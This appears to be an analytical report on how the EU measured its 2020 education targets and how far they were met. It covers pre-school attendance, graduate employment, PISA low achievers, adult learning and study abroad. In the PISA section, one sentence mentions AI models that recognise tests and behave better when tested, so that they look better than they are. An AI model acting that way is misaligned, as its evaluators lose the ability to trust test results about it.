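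Pre-school attendance was the only benchmark on which Brexit changed whether the EU met its target. All children in the UK attended, and removing the country lowered the EU average by half a point. That difference implies that British children were about a tenth of those counted, less than the UK's share of the EU population. Compulsory primary school starts at five in most of the UK, so the indicator covered roughly one year group there, compared with two or three in countries where children start at six or seven. The UK's departure also made most of the other averages slightly worse, and only early leaving improved, by 0.1 points.

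Errors in the data mattered almost as much. Greece's figure fell by 6.3 points in 2018, to 75.2%, because the Greek data for that year left out some three and four-year-olds. This was a break in series, like the one caused by the Austrian diplomas in the tertiary figures. Greece has a little over 2% of the EU's young children, so the omission lowered the EU-27 average by about 0.14 points, which was most of the 0.2-point gap between the EU and its target. With Greece at its 2017 level, the average would have been about 94.9%, still just short of the target.

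The indicator also covers more than nurseries. Irish children can start primary school before it is compulsory, and Ireland's rate of 100% includes those pupils.

### Compulsory attendance, quality and disadvantaged children

A government can raise pre-school attendance most directly by making it compulsory, and several did. Education in France has been compulsory from age three since 2019, and Hungary has the same starting age. Belgium lowered its starting age to five in September 2020, and by then Slovakia was moving to five and Bulgaria to four.

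These laws can't explain much of the progress towards the 2020 target. In 2018, attendance was already 100% in France and close to that in Belgium. In Bulgaria and Slovakia, where only about 82% of children attended, the laws could make a large difference, but they came after the last figures in the 2020 Monitor. The availability and price of places probably mattered more. Seven countries, including Germany, Denmark and Estonia, guaranteed every child a place starting at some age between 6 and 18 months, and another seven guaranteed a publicly subsidised place from the age of three. In Cyprus, attendance rose from 89.7% to 95.3% in two years, mostly because more children went to private pre-schools.

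A service counts towards the target only if it includes a minimum of educational activity, so childminding alone does not qualify. Beyond that minimum, the attendance rate does not measure quality. The Commission named Austria, Sweden, Denmark, Malta and Romania as countries where quality was uneven, and all but Romania had met the 95% target. Five years later, the European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2025* (2025) found that inspectors usually check what is easy to check, such as health rules and staff numbers. They often neglect what the children do all day, although that has a considerable effect on their development.

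The enrolment records also contain nothing about family background, so nobody can tell from them how many poor children attend. Household surveys, which do cover family background, show that disadvantaged children attend less, but they also count childcare with no educational content. This gap is serious because research suggests that pre-school helps disadvantaged children the most. When 95% of children attend, the remaining 5% may well be those who would gain most, and a government could reach the target without enrolling many of them. The 2025 Monitor names a shortage of places as the main obstacle, especially in disadvantaged areas, followed by cost and parents' low confidence in the service.

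### Graduate employment and the business cycle

In 2012, ministers set the graduate employment target at 82%, aiming to return to the rate of 2008, just before the financial crisis. The rate then fell, and the European Commission reported 76.1% for 2014 in its 2015 Monitor. By 2019 it had recovered to 81.5% in the EU-28 and 80.9% in the EU-27. The EU-27 rate in 2008 had been 81.8%, so after a decade of reforms recent graduates were slightly less likely to have a job than before the crisis.

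The employment rate of recent graduates in the EU fell six points between 2008 and 2014 and then rose five by 2019, changes that few people would attribute to the quality of schools and universities. The indicator covers only people who are new to the job market, and employers in a downturn stop hiring before they dismiss staff. The rate can therefore fall even if a government reforms all its vocational schools, or rise if it does nothing. Between 2010 and 2019 it rose strongly in Poland, Hungary and Ireland, rose only a little in Spain, Greece and Italy, and fell in France and Portugal. These differences seem to reflect economic growth much more than education policy.

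A recession may reduce early school leaving by giving students a reason to stay, but it also makes it harder for graduates to find work. One benchmark therefore tends to improve while the other worsens, which is roughly what happened from 2009 to 2014. A government could have credited its policies for the fall in early leaving and blamed the economy for the fall in graduate employment.

Comparing recent graduates with other young adults in the same country and year removes most of the effect of the economic cycle, since all of them face the same job market. The Commission made this comparison for 2019 and found that, across the EU-27, recent graduates of upper secondary vocational courses were 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job than the average young adult no longer studying. In Germany they were 10.6 points more likely, but in Latvia they were 15.5 points less likely. Latvia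 had passed the 82% target, so the official indicator did not reveal a problem with its vocational schools.

This measure has its own weakness, because the kinds of students who attend vocational schools differ between countries. Where mainly struggling students take vocational courses, graduates will do worse in the job market even if the teaching is good. Latvia and Lithuania had also been moving vocational training from upper secondary to higher levels since 2013, which changed who was left at the lower level. Still, ministers who wanted to know whether education was preparing people for work would have learned more from a target for the gap between graduates and other young adults than from a target for the rate itself.

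In 2024, 82.3% of recent graduates were employed, according to The Brussels Times' *Recent graduates in EU reach 82.3% employment rate*, so the EU has now passed the old target. But the EU replaced its old set of targets in 2021, and none of the seven new ones covers graduate employment. The nearest equivalent, according to the Basque Government's *Education and Training Monitor 2025* (2025), a summary for Spanish readers, is that by 2025 at least 60% of recent vocational graduates should have had some workplace training as part of their course. Firms take on fewer trainees in a recession, so this figure also depends on the economy, but education ministries have far more control over what a course contains than over how many jobs there are.

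### What the targets can take credit for

The target had practically nothing to do with the recovery in graduate employment. For early leaving, Spain and Portugal allow a rough comparison because they started the decade with the same rate. In 2011 the Council told five countries, including Spain but not Portugal, to act on early leaving. Between 2009 and 2019, Portugal's rate fell by 20.3 points and Spain's by 13.6. Those totals include changes from before the recommendation, and two countries prove little. Portugal was also under other pressure, having taken an international loan with many conditions in 2011. But if being singled out by the EU had been decisive, Spain would probably have done at least as well.

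The target may have helped to get programmes started. In 2011 governments agreed on a common approach to early leaving, with measures to prevent it, to step in when a student is at risk, and to bring dropouts back. A 2019 study for the Commission found that measures to bring dropouts back, such as second-chance schools, were comparatively well established across Europe, while a quarter of countries had marked gaps in prevention. Second-chance schools can lead to a real certificate, but they are also the quickest way to lower the indicator, because students stop counting as early leavers once they enrol. The 2020 Monitor describes two national programmes in detail, a system in Romania to spot students at risk and extra support for struggling schools in Spain. Both began in 2020, too late to affect the result.

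Pre-school attendance offers the best hint of a response to a target. For 2030, ministers raised the target to 96% and extended it to three-year-olds, which made it considerably harder to meet. In 2018 the EU-27 was 0.2 points short of the old target, but its rate under the new definition was 92.2%. Attendance from the age of three rose by one point in the six years to 2019 and by 1.8 points in the next four. The Commission attributes the growth to reforms that encouraged attendance, particularly among three-year-olds. Falling birth rates could also explain some of it, because they leave more places for each child.

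| Indicator | Target for 2020 | Successor for 2030, as set in 2021 | Latest EU-27 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leaving | below 10% | below 9% | 9.1% (2025) |
| Pre-school attendance | at least 95%, from age 4 | at least 96%, from age 3 | 94.6% (2023) |
| Graduate employment | at least 82% | none | 82.3% (2024) |

The 2021 targets may change again. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2026), ministers agreed that they needed adapting. The ministers also took note of a Commission evaluation that found a lack of systematic evidence on national reforms resulting from EU initiatives. Without such evidence, it is hard to tell whether any target caused a change in the figures.

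The early leaving rate is again just short of its target, and large countries again determine the average. Seventeen member states are already at or below 9%. Il Sole 24 Ore's *School drop out in the EU* reports that Italy's rate fell from 14.2% in 2020 to 8.2% in 2025. That is below the 10.2% the government had promised in its recovery plan, under which EU money depends on results. Because the fall was so quick and money depended on it, it would be worth checking whether the Italian completion rate rose by as much. Statistics Austria's *Education indicators* (2026) shows that Austria's rate rose by 1.9 points in one year, to 10.0%, a jump so sudden that changes in the survey, as well as in the schools, might explain it. Germany's rate rose from 10.3% in 2019 to 13.1% in 2025. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, so that rise alone added about half a point to the EU average.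 Without it, the EU would already have met its 2030 target.

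## Basic skills: the target measured by an outside test

The EU was further from its basic skills target at the end of the decade than at the start. The target was to have fewer than 15% of 15-year-olds be low achievers in each of reading, mathematics and science. In the 2018 PISA test, the last before the deadline, the share was more than 22% in each subject. This was the only one of the seven benchmarks that depended on a test, so governments had much less opportunity to improve the figure without improving students' skills.

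### How PISA defines a low achiever

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run PISA since 2000. It reports results in levels up to 6 and classes pupils below level 2 as low achievers. According to the European Commission's *The twin challenge of equity and excellence in basic skills* (2024), pupils at level 2 can use basic algorithms, apply simple scientific knowledge and interpret simple texts. The Commission treats level 2 as the minimum for taking an active part in society.

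*PISA 2022 Results* (Salinas and Avvisati) credits several outside organisations with technical work on the test, including ETS, an American testing company, and ACER, an Australian research institute. Participating countries oversee the programme through the PISA Governing Board, so it is not wholly independent of the governments it compares. But no single ministry can choose the questions or decide where level 2 begins.

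This design rules out the kind of reclassification that raised Austria's rate of tertiary attainment. The OECD samples pupils by age, from public and private schools and from academic and vocational tracks, and uses their test answers rather than their certificates. A government could make its school-leaving exam easier or turn vocational schools into academic ones without changing any scores. However, the European Commission's *Monitor Toolbox* counts only 15-year-olds in grade 7 or above, so a country that held its weakest pupils back in grade 6 would remove them from the figure. Few European pupils are likely to be that far behind at 15.

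### Improvement until 2012, then decline

The table gives the share of low achievers in the EU-27 for every PISA round since ministers adopted the target.

| Low achievers, EU-27 | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 19.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 22.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 29.5% | 33.9% |
| Science | 17.8% | 16.8% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

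The 2009 values come from charts the European Commission published with its 2021 Monitor, and the 2025 values come from a Commission analysis reported in The Brussels Times' *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school* (2026). The 2012 values are the 2022 shares minus the changes the Commission reports for 2012 to 2022. The countries covered vary slightly, since Spain is missing from the 2018 reading average and Luxembourg did not take part in 2022. The text of the 2020 Monitor gives 19.2% for reading in 2009, not 19.7%, but the share rises after 2012 in either case.

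Reading had begun improving before the target was set. The share of low achievers in the countries then in the EU fell from 23.1% in 2006 to 17.8% in 2012, according to a Commission analysis published by EU Reporter, and the Commission said the EU could meet the benchmark if the trend continued. At that pace, the share would have reached 15% in about 2015, but that year it was back above its 2009 level. Science results also improved slightly until 2012 and then worsened sharply, while mathematics results changed little until 2018.

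In 2018 Estonia, Finland and Poland met the target in all three subjects, but by 2022 only Estonia did. The average also hides a wide social gap. In 2022, 48% of EU pupils from the poorest quarter of families were low achievers in mathematics, compared with about 11% from the best-off quarter. The share of low achievers among well-off pupils was already below 15% in 20 countries, but no country was close to that level among poorer pupils, even Estonia, where the share was 24.6%.

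School closures during the pandemic probably explain part of the decline after 2018. Research on the closures found larger losses in mathematics than in reading, and PISA recorded the same pattern in 2022. But the closures cannot explain why reading and science were already getting worse between 2012 and 2018. The share of low achievers in reading also rose faster after schools had reopened, by 5.1 points from 2022 to 2025 compared with 3.7 points from 2018 to 2022. The pupils tested in 2025 were about ten when schools closed, though, so they may have missed lessons that mattered a good deal for later reading.

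Ministers kept the 15% target for 2030, and in reading and mathematics the EU's share is now more than twice that. The EU also aims for at least 12% of pupils to be top performers (level 5 or 6) in each subject. The 2025 shares were 4.8% in reading, 6.4% in science and 6.8% in mathematics.

### Was PISA the only honest figure?

During the same years, early leaving fell and tertiary attainment rose. Eurostat's *SDG 4* (2023) reports significant progress in participation and attainment but continued deterioration in test results. This contrast does not by itself show that governments improved the numbers simply because they could influence them, or that only the outside test reflected what was happening in schools.

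One problem with this conclusion is that the figures describe different people. The 30- to 34-year-olds in the 2019 attainment figure turned 15 between about 2000 and 2004, and the 18- to 24-year-olds in the early leaving figure between about 2010 and 2016. Pupils who took PISA in 2018 were too young to appear in either figure, so their poor results cannot show that the extra diplomas and certificates were worth less. Showing that would require testing the young adults who hold them.

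Skills are also much harder to change than enrolment. A parliament can make pre-school compulsory from a certain date, but it can't legislate reading comprehension, and any improvement in teaching has to last for years before it affects results at age 15. Pupils tested in 2012 had spent about seven of their ten school years under policies that predated the target, so the target can explain little of their good results. Pupils tested in 2018 did worse, even though they had started school in about 2008 or 2009 and their schooling coincided almost exactly with the target.

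Results followed much the same course elsewhere, so the EU's results are not evidence that the target did harm. The OECD found that across its member countries, many of them outside the EU, science results peaked in 2009 and reading results in 2012, while mathematics results stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped. The Commission compared the EU with Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and found that the EU's trends from 2012 to 2022 were similar or slightly more negative. These four countries are the closest thing to a comparison group for any of the seven benchmarks, although the UK was under the same target until it left the EU and three of the four had sampling problems in 2022. If the target had made much difference, the EU should have done better than countries without one.

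Another explanation for the decline is that the mix of pupils changed. In Germany, the share with a migrant background doubled from 13% in 2012 to 26% in 2022, according to Brussels Signal (2023). Pupils born abroad often take the test in a language they don't speak at home. In 2018, the share of low achievers in reading was 40 percentage points higher among German pupils born abroad than among those without a migrant background, the widest gap in the EU. If that gap applied to all the additional migrant pupils, they would have raised Germany's share of low achievers by about 5 points. This estimate is high, since most pupils with a migrant background were born in Germany and largely catch up. Germany's share rose by more than the EU's 8.2 points between 2012 and 2022, so migration can explain some of the rise but not most of it. In Poland and Bulgaria, fewer than 5% of pupils had a migrant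 background in 2018, and low achievement in both countries still rose by more than the EU average.

The test also changed in 2015, when most countries moved PISA from paper to computers, and some of the largest jumps date from that round. Figures from KSH, Hungary's statistical office, show how abrupt those jumps could be.

| Low achievers, Hungary | 2009 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
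| Reading | 17.6% | 19.7% | 27.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mathematics | 22.3% | 28.1% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| Science | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 22.9% |

Hungary met the target in science when ministers adopted it, but six years later more than a quarter of its pupils were low achievers in the subject. Its share of low achievers rose by 8 percentage points in three years in two subjects and did not rise in the third, which is difficult to attribute to teaching alone. The OECD adjusts scores to keep rounds comparable. That adjustment may have been imperfect, in which case some of the EU's decline between 2012 and 2015 reflects an unmarked break in the series. Most countries used computer tests throughout the period of the later declines, so this objection does not apply to those declines.

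The PISA benchmark was therefore the hardest to influence, but worse PISA results do not disprove the gains on other benchmarks. Early leaving fell, as the completion rate confirms, even though reading got worse, and both can happen in the same school system.

### Who takes the test, and how hard they try

Governments could still affect PISA results by influencing which pupils take the test. The rules allow schools to leave out some pupils with disabilities or with little knowledge of the test language, within limits, and other pupils are absent or refuse to take part. If 20 of every 100 pupils are low achievers and a country leaves out five of those 20, the measured share falls from 20% to 15.8% (15 of 95), which is nearly enough to meet the target.

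The OECD checks for this and publishes warnings. In 2022 Denmark, Ireland, Latvia and the Netherlands each missed at least one sampling standard. Three of them ranked directly behind Estonia in mathematics, and Ireland was one of two countries below 15% in reading. A missed standard is not evidence that a government picked its pupils, and all four countries had also done better than the EU average in mathematics in 2018, though the pattern looks suspicious. Ireland and the Netherlands had also moved the test from spring to autumn, which can affect pupils' motivation. The problem has little effect on the EU average because the four countries have about 7% of the EU-27's population. Even if the true share of low achievers in each were 5 points higher, the average would rise by less than 0.4 points.

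Spain's case was different because the OECD, not the Spanish government, withheld its reading results. An unusually large number of Spanish pupils had rushed through some easy questions in a way that could not reflect their reading ability. The omission probably had little effect on the EU figure. Spain has about a tenth of the EU-27's population, so its share of low achievers would have had to differ from the rest by 5 percentage points to move the average by half a point. In 2023 Eurostat still excluded Spain from the 2018 average.

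The episode points to a more basic weakness of PISA, that pupils get nothing for doing well. Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus* also describes a high level of rushed answers there. If pupils across Europe have gradually become less willing to concentrate on a long test that does not count, the share of low achievers would rise even if pupils' skills had not changed. AI models that recognise tests raise a related problem, but they can make themselves look better than they are by behaving better when tested, whereas bored pupils make a school system look worse.

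A ministry can also prepare for the test. In Greece, more than 8,500 pupils in 245 schools took part in PISA 2025, and the education ministry attributed the higher turnout to a preparation strategy larger than any it had tried before, according to the Greek news site voucherergasia.gr. Higher turnout makes the result more reliable, but may well lower it, since absent pupils are often weak ones. If preparation included practising PISA questions, that practice would raise the result and make it less reliable.

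Governments can also decline to take part in a round, but this only delays bad news. Luxembourg has no results for 2022, and when it returned in 2025, its scores in all three subjects were considerably lower than in 2018 (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

There is little sign that schools concentrated on pupils just below the line. If they had, the share of low achievers should have fallen, perhaps at the expense of the best pupils. Instead, that share rose, while the share of top performers in mathematics fell from about 12.6% in 2012 to 11.0% in 2018 and 7.9% in 2022. Countries with few low achievers also tend to have many top performers, which suggests that good schools help both groups.

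### What governments did about their results

PISA could not show a minister whether last year's reform was working. It produced new figures only once every three years, so most yearly editions of the Monitor repeated earlier results. The pandemic then delayed the next round, so the 2018 results, published in December 2019, remained the latest until December 2023, and the Commission used them in the Monitors for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Many of the national changes were also too small to distinguish from chance, since PISA tests only a sample of pupils. In mathematics, the share of low achievers changed by a statistically significant amount in only four countries between 2015 and 2018, falling in Cyprus and Latvia and rising in Romania and Germany.

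New results did attract attention. The best-known case is Germany, where poor results in the early 2000s caused a "PISA shock" and the country began improving its schools. By 2022 much of the improvement had gone. Ireland is a more encouraging example. It adopted a national strategy for literacy and numeracy and gave extra support to disadvantaged schools. Ireland and Slovenia were the only member states where low achievement in reading fell significantly between 2009 and 2018, and the European Commission credits Ireland's programmes for its results.

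It is hard to tell from such cases whether PISA, or even the reforms, caused the change. Governments tend to act after an unusually bad result, and such a result is often partly due to bad luck in the sample. When it is, the next result will usually be better whatever the government does. There is also no comparison group of member states that never took the test.

Education reform has been common across Europe, but results have rarely improved. *Structural indicators for monitoring education and training systems in Europe 2022* (Eurydice, 2022) lists major national reforms since 2015, and *Addressing underachievement in literacy, mathematics and science* (Eurydice, 2025) covers policy changes since 2020. *Mapping evidence of decline in basic skills and potential contributing factors* (Sankalaite, 2025), a report for the Commission, concluded that years of reform had not produced better results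 in core subjects. The reforms had concentrated on inclusion and digital technology, and Sankalaite suggests that governments' goals were not well matched to pupils' learning. If so, many governments were not really pursuing the benchmark, and the failure to meet it is weak evidence about whether a determined effort to teach reading and mathematics would have worked.

This was closer to no response than to any distortion Goodhart's law would predict. Governments mostly did not manipulate the figure, and had few ways to do so, but the features that protected it from manipulation also made it unrewarding to pursue. A minister would have had to start an expensive reform whose results might appear two elections later, for a target that applied only to the EU average.

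The Commission responded to the 2025 results in November 2026 with an education package that includes a proposed recommendation to member states on basic skills. Such recommendations are not binding, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) notes. The package will also link schools from different countries in alliances, each with a measurable plan to improve pupils' results in at least one basic skill, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). Schools will need to measure progress more often than PISA does, and if they choose their own tests, they will have far more influence over the results than they have over PISA's.

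## Adult learning and study abroad: targets that were badly measured

Participation in adult learning rose from 7.8% in 2010 to 10.8% in 2019, against a goal of 15%. At that pace the EU would have needed until about 2032 to reach the target. The figure was low partly because the Labour Force Survey counted only learning in the previous four weeks, while most adults who learn take only one or two short courses a year.

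A second EU survey, the Adult Education Survey, covers the previous twelve months. By this measure, participation was 37.9% in 2016. The figure rises to 44.4% when it includes people whose only learning was guided on-the-job training from a tutor. The European Commission conceded in the 2020 Monitor that people usually read the four-week rate as if it covered a whole year.

### How much a four-week window misses

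The Labour Force Survey counts a course if the interview takes place during it or within four weeks of its end. Someone who takes one unbroken two-week course a year would therefore be counted if interviewed in six of the year's 52 weeks. If the interview is equally likely to fall on any date, that is a chance of about 12%. If all of the 37.9% had learned in this way, the survey's participation rate would have been only 4.4%.

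Two weeks is a realistic length, since the average course outside the formal system lasted 75 hours in 2016, or about ten working days. Courses vary in length, but each extra week adds the same amount to the chance, so a mixture of unbroken courses averaging two weeks gives the same result.

The actual rate was more than twice as high as this calculation suggests, and formal study explains part of the difference. Almost 6% of adults were in formal education at some point in the year and just over 3% in any four-week period, so a formal student had about an even chance of being counted. For other courses, the four-week rate was just above 8%, and the yearly rate, excluding on-the-job training, was between 32% and 38%. These learners had a 20–25% chance of being counted, about what one would expect if they took two separate courses a year or spread one course over eight weeks.

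| One person's learning in a year | Weeks in which an interview would pick it up | Chance of being counted |
|---|---|---|
| A one-day course | about 4 | 8% |
| 75 hours full-time over two weeks | 6 | 12% |
| Two two-week courses, more than a month apart | 12 | 23% |
| 75 hours in weekly evening classes of three hours | about 28 | 54% |

The second and fourth people in the table learn for the same number of hours, but the survey is more than four times as likely to count the one who goes to evening classes. A government could therefore have raised its rate by spreading the same courses over more weeks. There is no sign that any government did this, and few education ministers could have done it on a large scale, because employers pay for most adult learning in the EU.

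The Labour Force Survey also defines learning outside the formal system more narrowly than the Adult Education Survey, and the Commission suspected that many national offices were still missing some of it. Countries differed much more in the Labour Force Survey than in the Adult Education Survey, so a country's rank partly reflected how its statisticians asked the question. On-the-job training makes comparison even harder. In Czechia, 23.3% of adults had only on-the-job training in 2016, more than took part in all other kinds of learning combined.

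In the Adult Education Survey, participation in courses outside the formal system, including on-the-job training, rose from 31.6% in 2007 to 42.6% in 2016. Some countries changed their methods in that time, so the true increase may have been smaller, but adult learning probably grew more than the official indicator showed.

### A new target in place of the missed one

At the end of 2019, the Commission revised the rules for the Labour Force Survey so that, from 2022, interviewers would also ask every two years about learning in the previous twelve months. In 2021 the EU set new targets for adult participation in learning of 47% by 2025 and 60% by 2030. Cedefop's *Measuring participation in adult learning* (2024) attributes the increase in the target from 15% to 60% to the longer reference period.

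Neither number can be compared directly with the old target, but a rough conversion is possible. The four-week rate of 10.8% was about 28% of the yearly rate of 37.9%. At that ratio, a four-week rate of 15% would mean a yearly rate of about 53%. Later figures (a four-week rate of 12.7% in 2023 and a yearly rate of 39.5% in 2022) give about 47%. The 2025 target was therefore no more demanding than the one the EU had just missed, and governments had five more years to reach it. The 2030 target was harder, equivalent to a four-week rate between 17% and 19%.

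The first results from the new question were surprisingly low. Officials had set the targets using the Adult Education Survey, the only source with yearly figures at the time, but planned to monitor them with the Labour Force Survey. The two surveys' results for 2022 differed by 14.4 percentage points, even after Cedefop removed on-the-job training from the comparison.

| Participation in the previous twelve months | EU rate in 2022 | Distance from the 47% target |
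|---|---|---|
| Labour Force Survey | 25.1% | 21.9 points |
| Adult Education Survey, without on-the-job training | 39.5% | 7.5 points |
| Adult Education Survey, with on-the-job training | 46.6% | 0.4 points |

The Labour Force Survey is mainly about jobs, so it has less room for questions about learning. Its interviewers also more often accept one household member's answers on behalf of another. These answers probably miss many short courses, because a respondent can easily forget a two-day course that their partner took ten months ago. In 2023, the survey's four-week rate was almost half its yearly rate. That would be plausible if most people took long courses, but it is hard to reconcile with an average of 75 hours.

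By 2024 the yearly rate in the Labour Force Survey had risen to 28.1%, according to Romania Insider's *Romania ranks low among EU countries by lifelong learning rate* (2026). If it keeps rising by about 1.5 points a year, it will reach 60% in the mid-2040s. The rate in the Adult Education Survey rose more slowly, from 37.4% in 2016 to 39.5% in 2022. That rise is also less certain, because France, Italy and Romania, which have about a third of the EU's population, had breaks in their series.

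Two committees of national experts, including the Standing Group on Indicators and Benchmarks, have indicated that they prefer the Adult Education Survey measure that excludes on-the-job training. The European Commission's *Comparative report*, part of a later Monitor, uses that measure and gives 39.5%. This suits governments, since it is by far the higher of the two comparable figures. It is also probably the right choice, because both Eurostat and Cedefop consider that survey more accurate.

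The Adult Education Survey takes place only every six years, so the next round after 2022 is due in 2028. The Labour Force Survey includes its question about learning over the past 12 months in 2024 and 2026. Neither survey will produce a 12-month figure for 2025, the year of the first target. Adding on-the-job training would bring the EU within half a percentage point of the 47% target, but the target was calculated without it, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

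### Who still answers for the 15%?

Eurostat still publishes the four-week rate. It fell to 9.1% in 2020, probably because of the pandemic, and had recovered to 12.7% by 2023. Trading Economics' *Adult participation in learning* gives a record 13.7% for 2025, still short of the 15% target five years after the deadline. Part of the rise since 2020 may come from a change of method in 2021, which caused a break in the series.

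The EU no longer has an overall target on this measure, so nobody has to explain the shortfall. It still uses the four-week window for unemployed adults, and aimed to have 20% of them learning by 2025. Their rate was 14.1% in 2023. The EU also wanted 30% of adults with little education to take part in learning each year by 2025, but their participation had risen by only one point in six years, to 18.9%. Cedefop expected the EU to miss both targets.

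Ireland kept the old measure, the four-week rate, for its national target of 15% by 2025. SOLAS (2025), the country's further education authority, reported that participation had reached 16%. In an earlier edition of its report, SOLAS warned that the Irish target and the EU's new ones "are not comparable". Despite its faults, the four-week rate was good enough to show whether Ireland had met its own target.

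The EU had sound reasons to change the measure. Statisticians had criticised the four-week window for years, and the Commission began replacing it before the deadline. The Labour Force Survey's yearly question would also have been a poor way to make the figures look better. But ministers could have kept the old target alongside the new one for a few years, or published an estimate of what the old 15% target equalled under the new measure. Raters who revise an AI scorecard's criteria could do the same.

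### Study abroad: figures that only other countries have

In 2011, ministers adopted a target for 20% of graduates to have studied abroad, before any statistics existed to measure it. International organisations had counted foreign students since the 1990s but had not collected data on graduates. A Eurostat task force had to work out a method, and in 2013 a regulation required member states to supply the figures.

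The indicator covers two kinds of stay. Credit mobility is a temporary period abroad during a degree at home, such as an Erasmus semester. The student's own university knows about it, so the country of origin can report it. Degree mobility means taking a whole degree in another country. If a Slovak school-leaver graduates in Prague, Slovakia has no record of the degree, and the Czech authorities must report both the degree and where the graduate came from. The calculation is:

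share abroad = (graduates with a foreign degree + other graduates with a stay abroad) / all graduates originating in the EU

The EU therefore depended on data from every country where its students might graduate, many of which had no obligation to provide it. Flisi and Sánchez-Barrioluengo (2018), in *Learning Mobility II*, made the first full estimate, for the academic year 2015/16, using data from 41 destination countries. They estimated that about 15% of EU students abroad were in countries with no usable data on graduates. The United States had 8% of all EU students abroad, and France had 6%. France was legally required to report but could not yet do so.

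Countries also defined a graduate's country of origin differently. Officially, it is the country where the person finished upper secondary school, but in 2018 Italy, Hungary and Slovakia used citizenship, and Estonia, Ireland and Slovenia used usual residence. A Romanian citizen who grew up in Italy and graduated there could therefore count as a Romanian who had studied abroad, so Romania's rate depended partly on how Italy recorded its graduates. An Italian citizen who went to school in Germany and returned to Italy for university would not count as mobile.

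The figures for study abroad had errors in both directions. Four countries could not tell which of their graduates with a temporary stay abroad had also gone abroad for a whole degree, so they may have counted some people twice. Ireland and Slovakia had no data on temporary stays at all. The 2020 Monitor reports that 0.0% of graduates from Greece and Slovenia had made a temporary stay, which is implausible because both countries take part in Erasmus.

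### Why 13.5% was enough to show a miss

The published estimates rose quickly, but most of the rise came from better coverage.

| Academic year | Share of graduates who studied abroad | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 2.9% | Whole degrees only, with many destinations missing |
| 2015/16 | 10.7% | Temporary stays (7.6%) and whole degrees (3.1%), EU-28 |
| 2017/18 | 13.5% | Temporary stays (9.1%) and whole degrees (4.3%), EU-27 |

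Even the last two figures are not properly comparable. Between the two, France began reporting its foreign graduates, about 11,000 of whom came from other EU countries. With roughly 3.9 million EU graduates a year, that alone added about 0.3 percentage points. Belgium supplied data on temporary stays for the first time, and the United Kingdom dropped out of the average. The rates of individual countries changed less than the total. The Netherlands went from 23.2% to 25.3% and Bulgaria from 8.9% to 10.2%, while Finland fell from 19.5% to 19.2%.

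In 2020 the Commission blamed the incomplete calculation mainly on missing data from the United States. That explanation was fair, but stressing the gap made the result sound more uncertain than it was, because the EU had clearly missed the 20% target. If the United States took 8% of the EU's degree students abroad, including them would raise the share with a foreign degree from 4.3% to about 4.7%, and the total to about 13.9%. The total would reach 20% only if the true number of foreign degrees were two and a half times the number recorded. Flisi and Sánchez-Barrioluengo also considered the underestimate small for the EU as a whole, though it could be large for particular countries.

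National rates reflect geography more than policy. Only Luxembourg, Cyprus and the Netherlands were above 20% in 2018. In Luxembourg, a small country with large neighbours, 74.1% of graduates had taken their whole degree abroad. The EU contributed mainly through Erasmus and similar programmes, which funded about half of all temporary stays.

The framework that ministers adopted in 2021 had no target for study abroad. The Lifelong Learning Platform, a network of education organisations, objected that this left no way to measure progress towards one of the framework's main aims. The 20% target also applied to the wider European Higher Education Area, a group of 48 countries. Before those countries' ministers met in Tirana in 2024, the European University Association suggested that the ministers redefine the target. The PIE News reported that the association saw a choice between abandoning an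 "unattainable" benchmark and greatly expanding what it covered.

The EU has since set a higher target of 23% by 2030. According to ACA, the 2025 Monitor put the rate at 11%. Pandemic travel restrictions probably explain much of the fall from 13.5%, but so many changes in coverage make the two figures hard to compare.

### The vocational target that nobody could measure

The 6% target for vocational students usually required a stay abroad of at least two weeks. No common data existed for it either. Eurostat's task force concluded that only a household survey could cover an age group as broad as 18 to 34.

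Sixteen countries ran a pilot survey in 2014. On average, 3.1% of the young people in question had trained abroad, but the European Commission reported that the results were fully reliable in only six countries. In Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania they were too poor to publish.

Surveys are bad at measuring rare events. The pilot treated a result as reliable if its sampling error was below 15% of the estimate. For a share of 3.1%, a simple random sample would need about 1,400 young people with a vocational qualification to meet that threshold, many more than a general survey can easily find in a small country. Even then, the true share could lie between about 2.2% and 4.0%. Cutting the error to 5% would require a sample nine times as large.

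The pilot also suggests that the target was very ambitious, which ministers could not have known when they set it. Many of the people the target covered had finished their training before 2011, so new programmes could not help them. If these people made up half the group and 3% of them had been abroad, about 9% of the other half would have had to go for the average to reach 6%.

The Commission proposed using school records instead, and twelve of the fifteen governments that replied agreed in principle. But those records cover only current students, not everyone up to the age of 34, so the definition would also have had to change. In 2017 the Commission thought it unlikely that anyone could assess the target before 2020, and no one could.

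Both study abroad targets started without enough data, but only the one for graduates came with a legal duty to report. Within seven years, most member states were supplying usable figures for graduates. The pilot for vocational training was voluntary, and four of the twenty countries that had signed up never carried it out. The graduate benchmark led governments to collect new statistics, though it may not have increased study abroad by much.

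### The language benchmark that ministers rejected

For languages, the Commission collected data before proposing a target. It organised a European survey that tested pupils near the end of lower secondary school and found that 42% were independent users of their first foreign language, able to hold a simple conversation. The Commission's *Language competences for employability, mobility and growth* (2012) proposed raising this share to 50% by 2020. It also proposed raising the share of lower secondary pupils studying at least two foreign languages from 61% to 75%.

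Ministers kept the idea of an indicator but removed the target. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on multilingualism and the development of language competences* (2014) defines the indicator as the share of pupils who reach the independent level in the most widely taught foreign language, and sets no target percentage or date. Countries could test pupils at 14 or 16 instead of 15 and use national data instead of a common test, and any assessment was to require "minimal resources" from schools. The European Commission later stated that the Council had rejected its benchmark.

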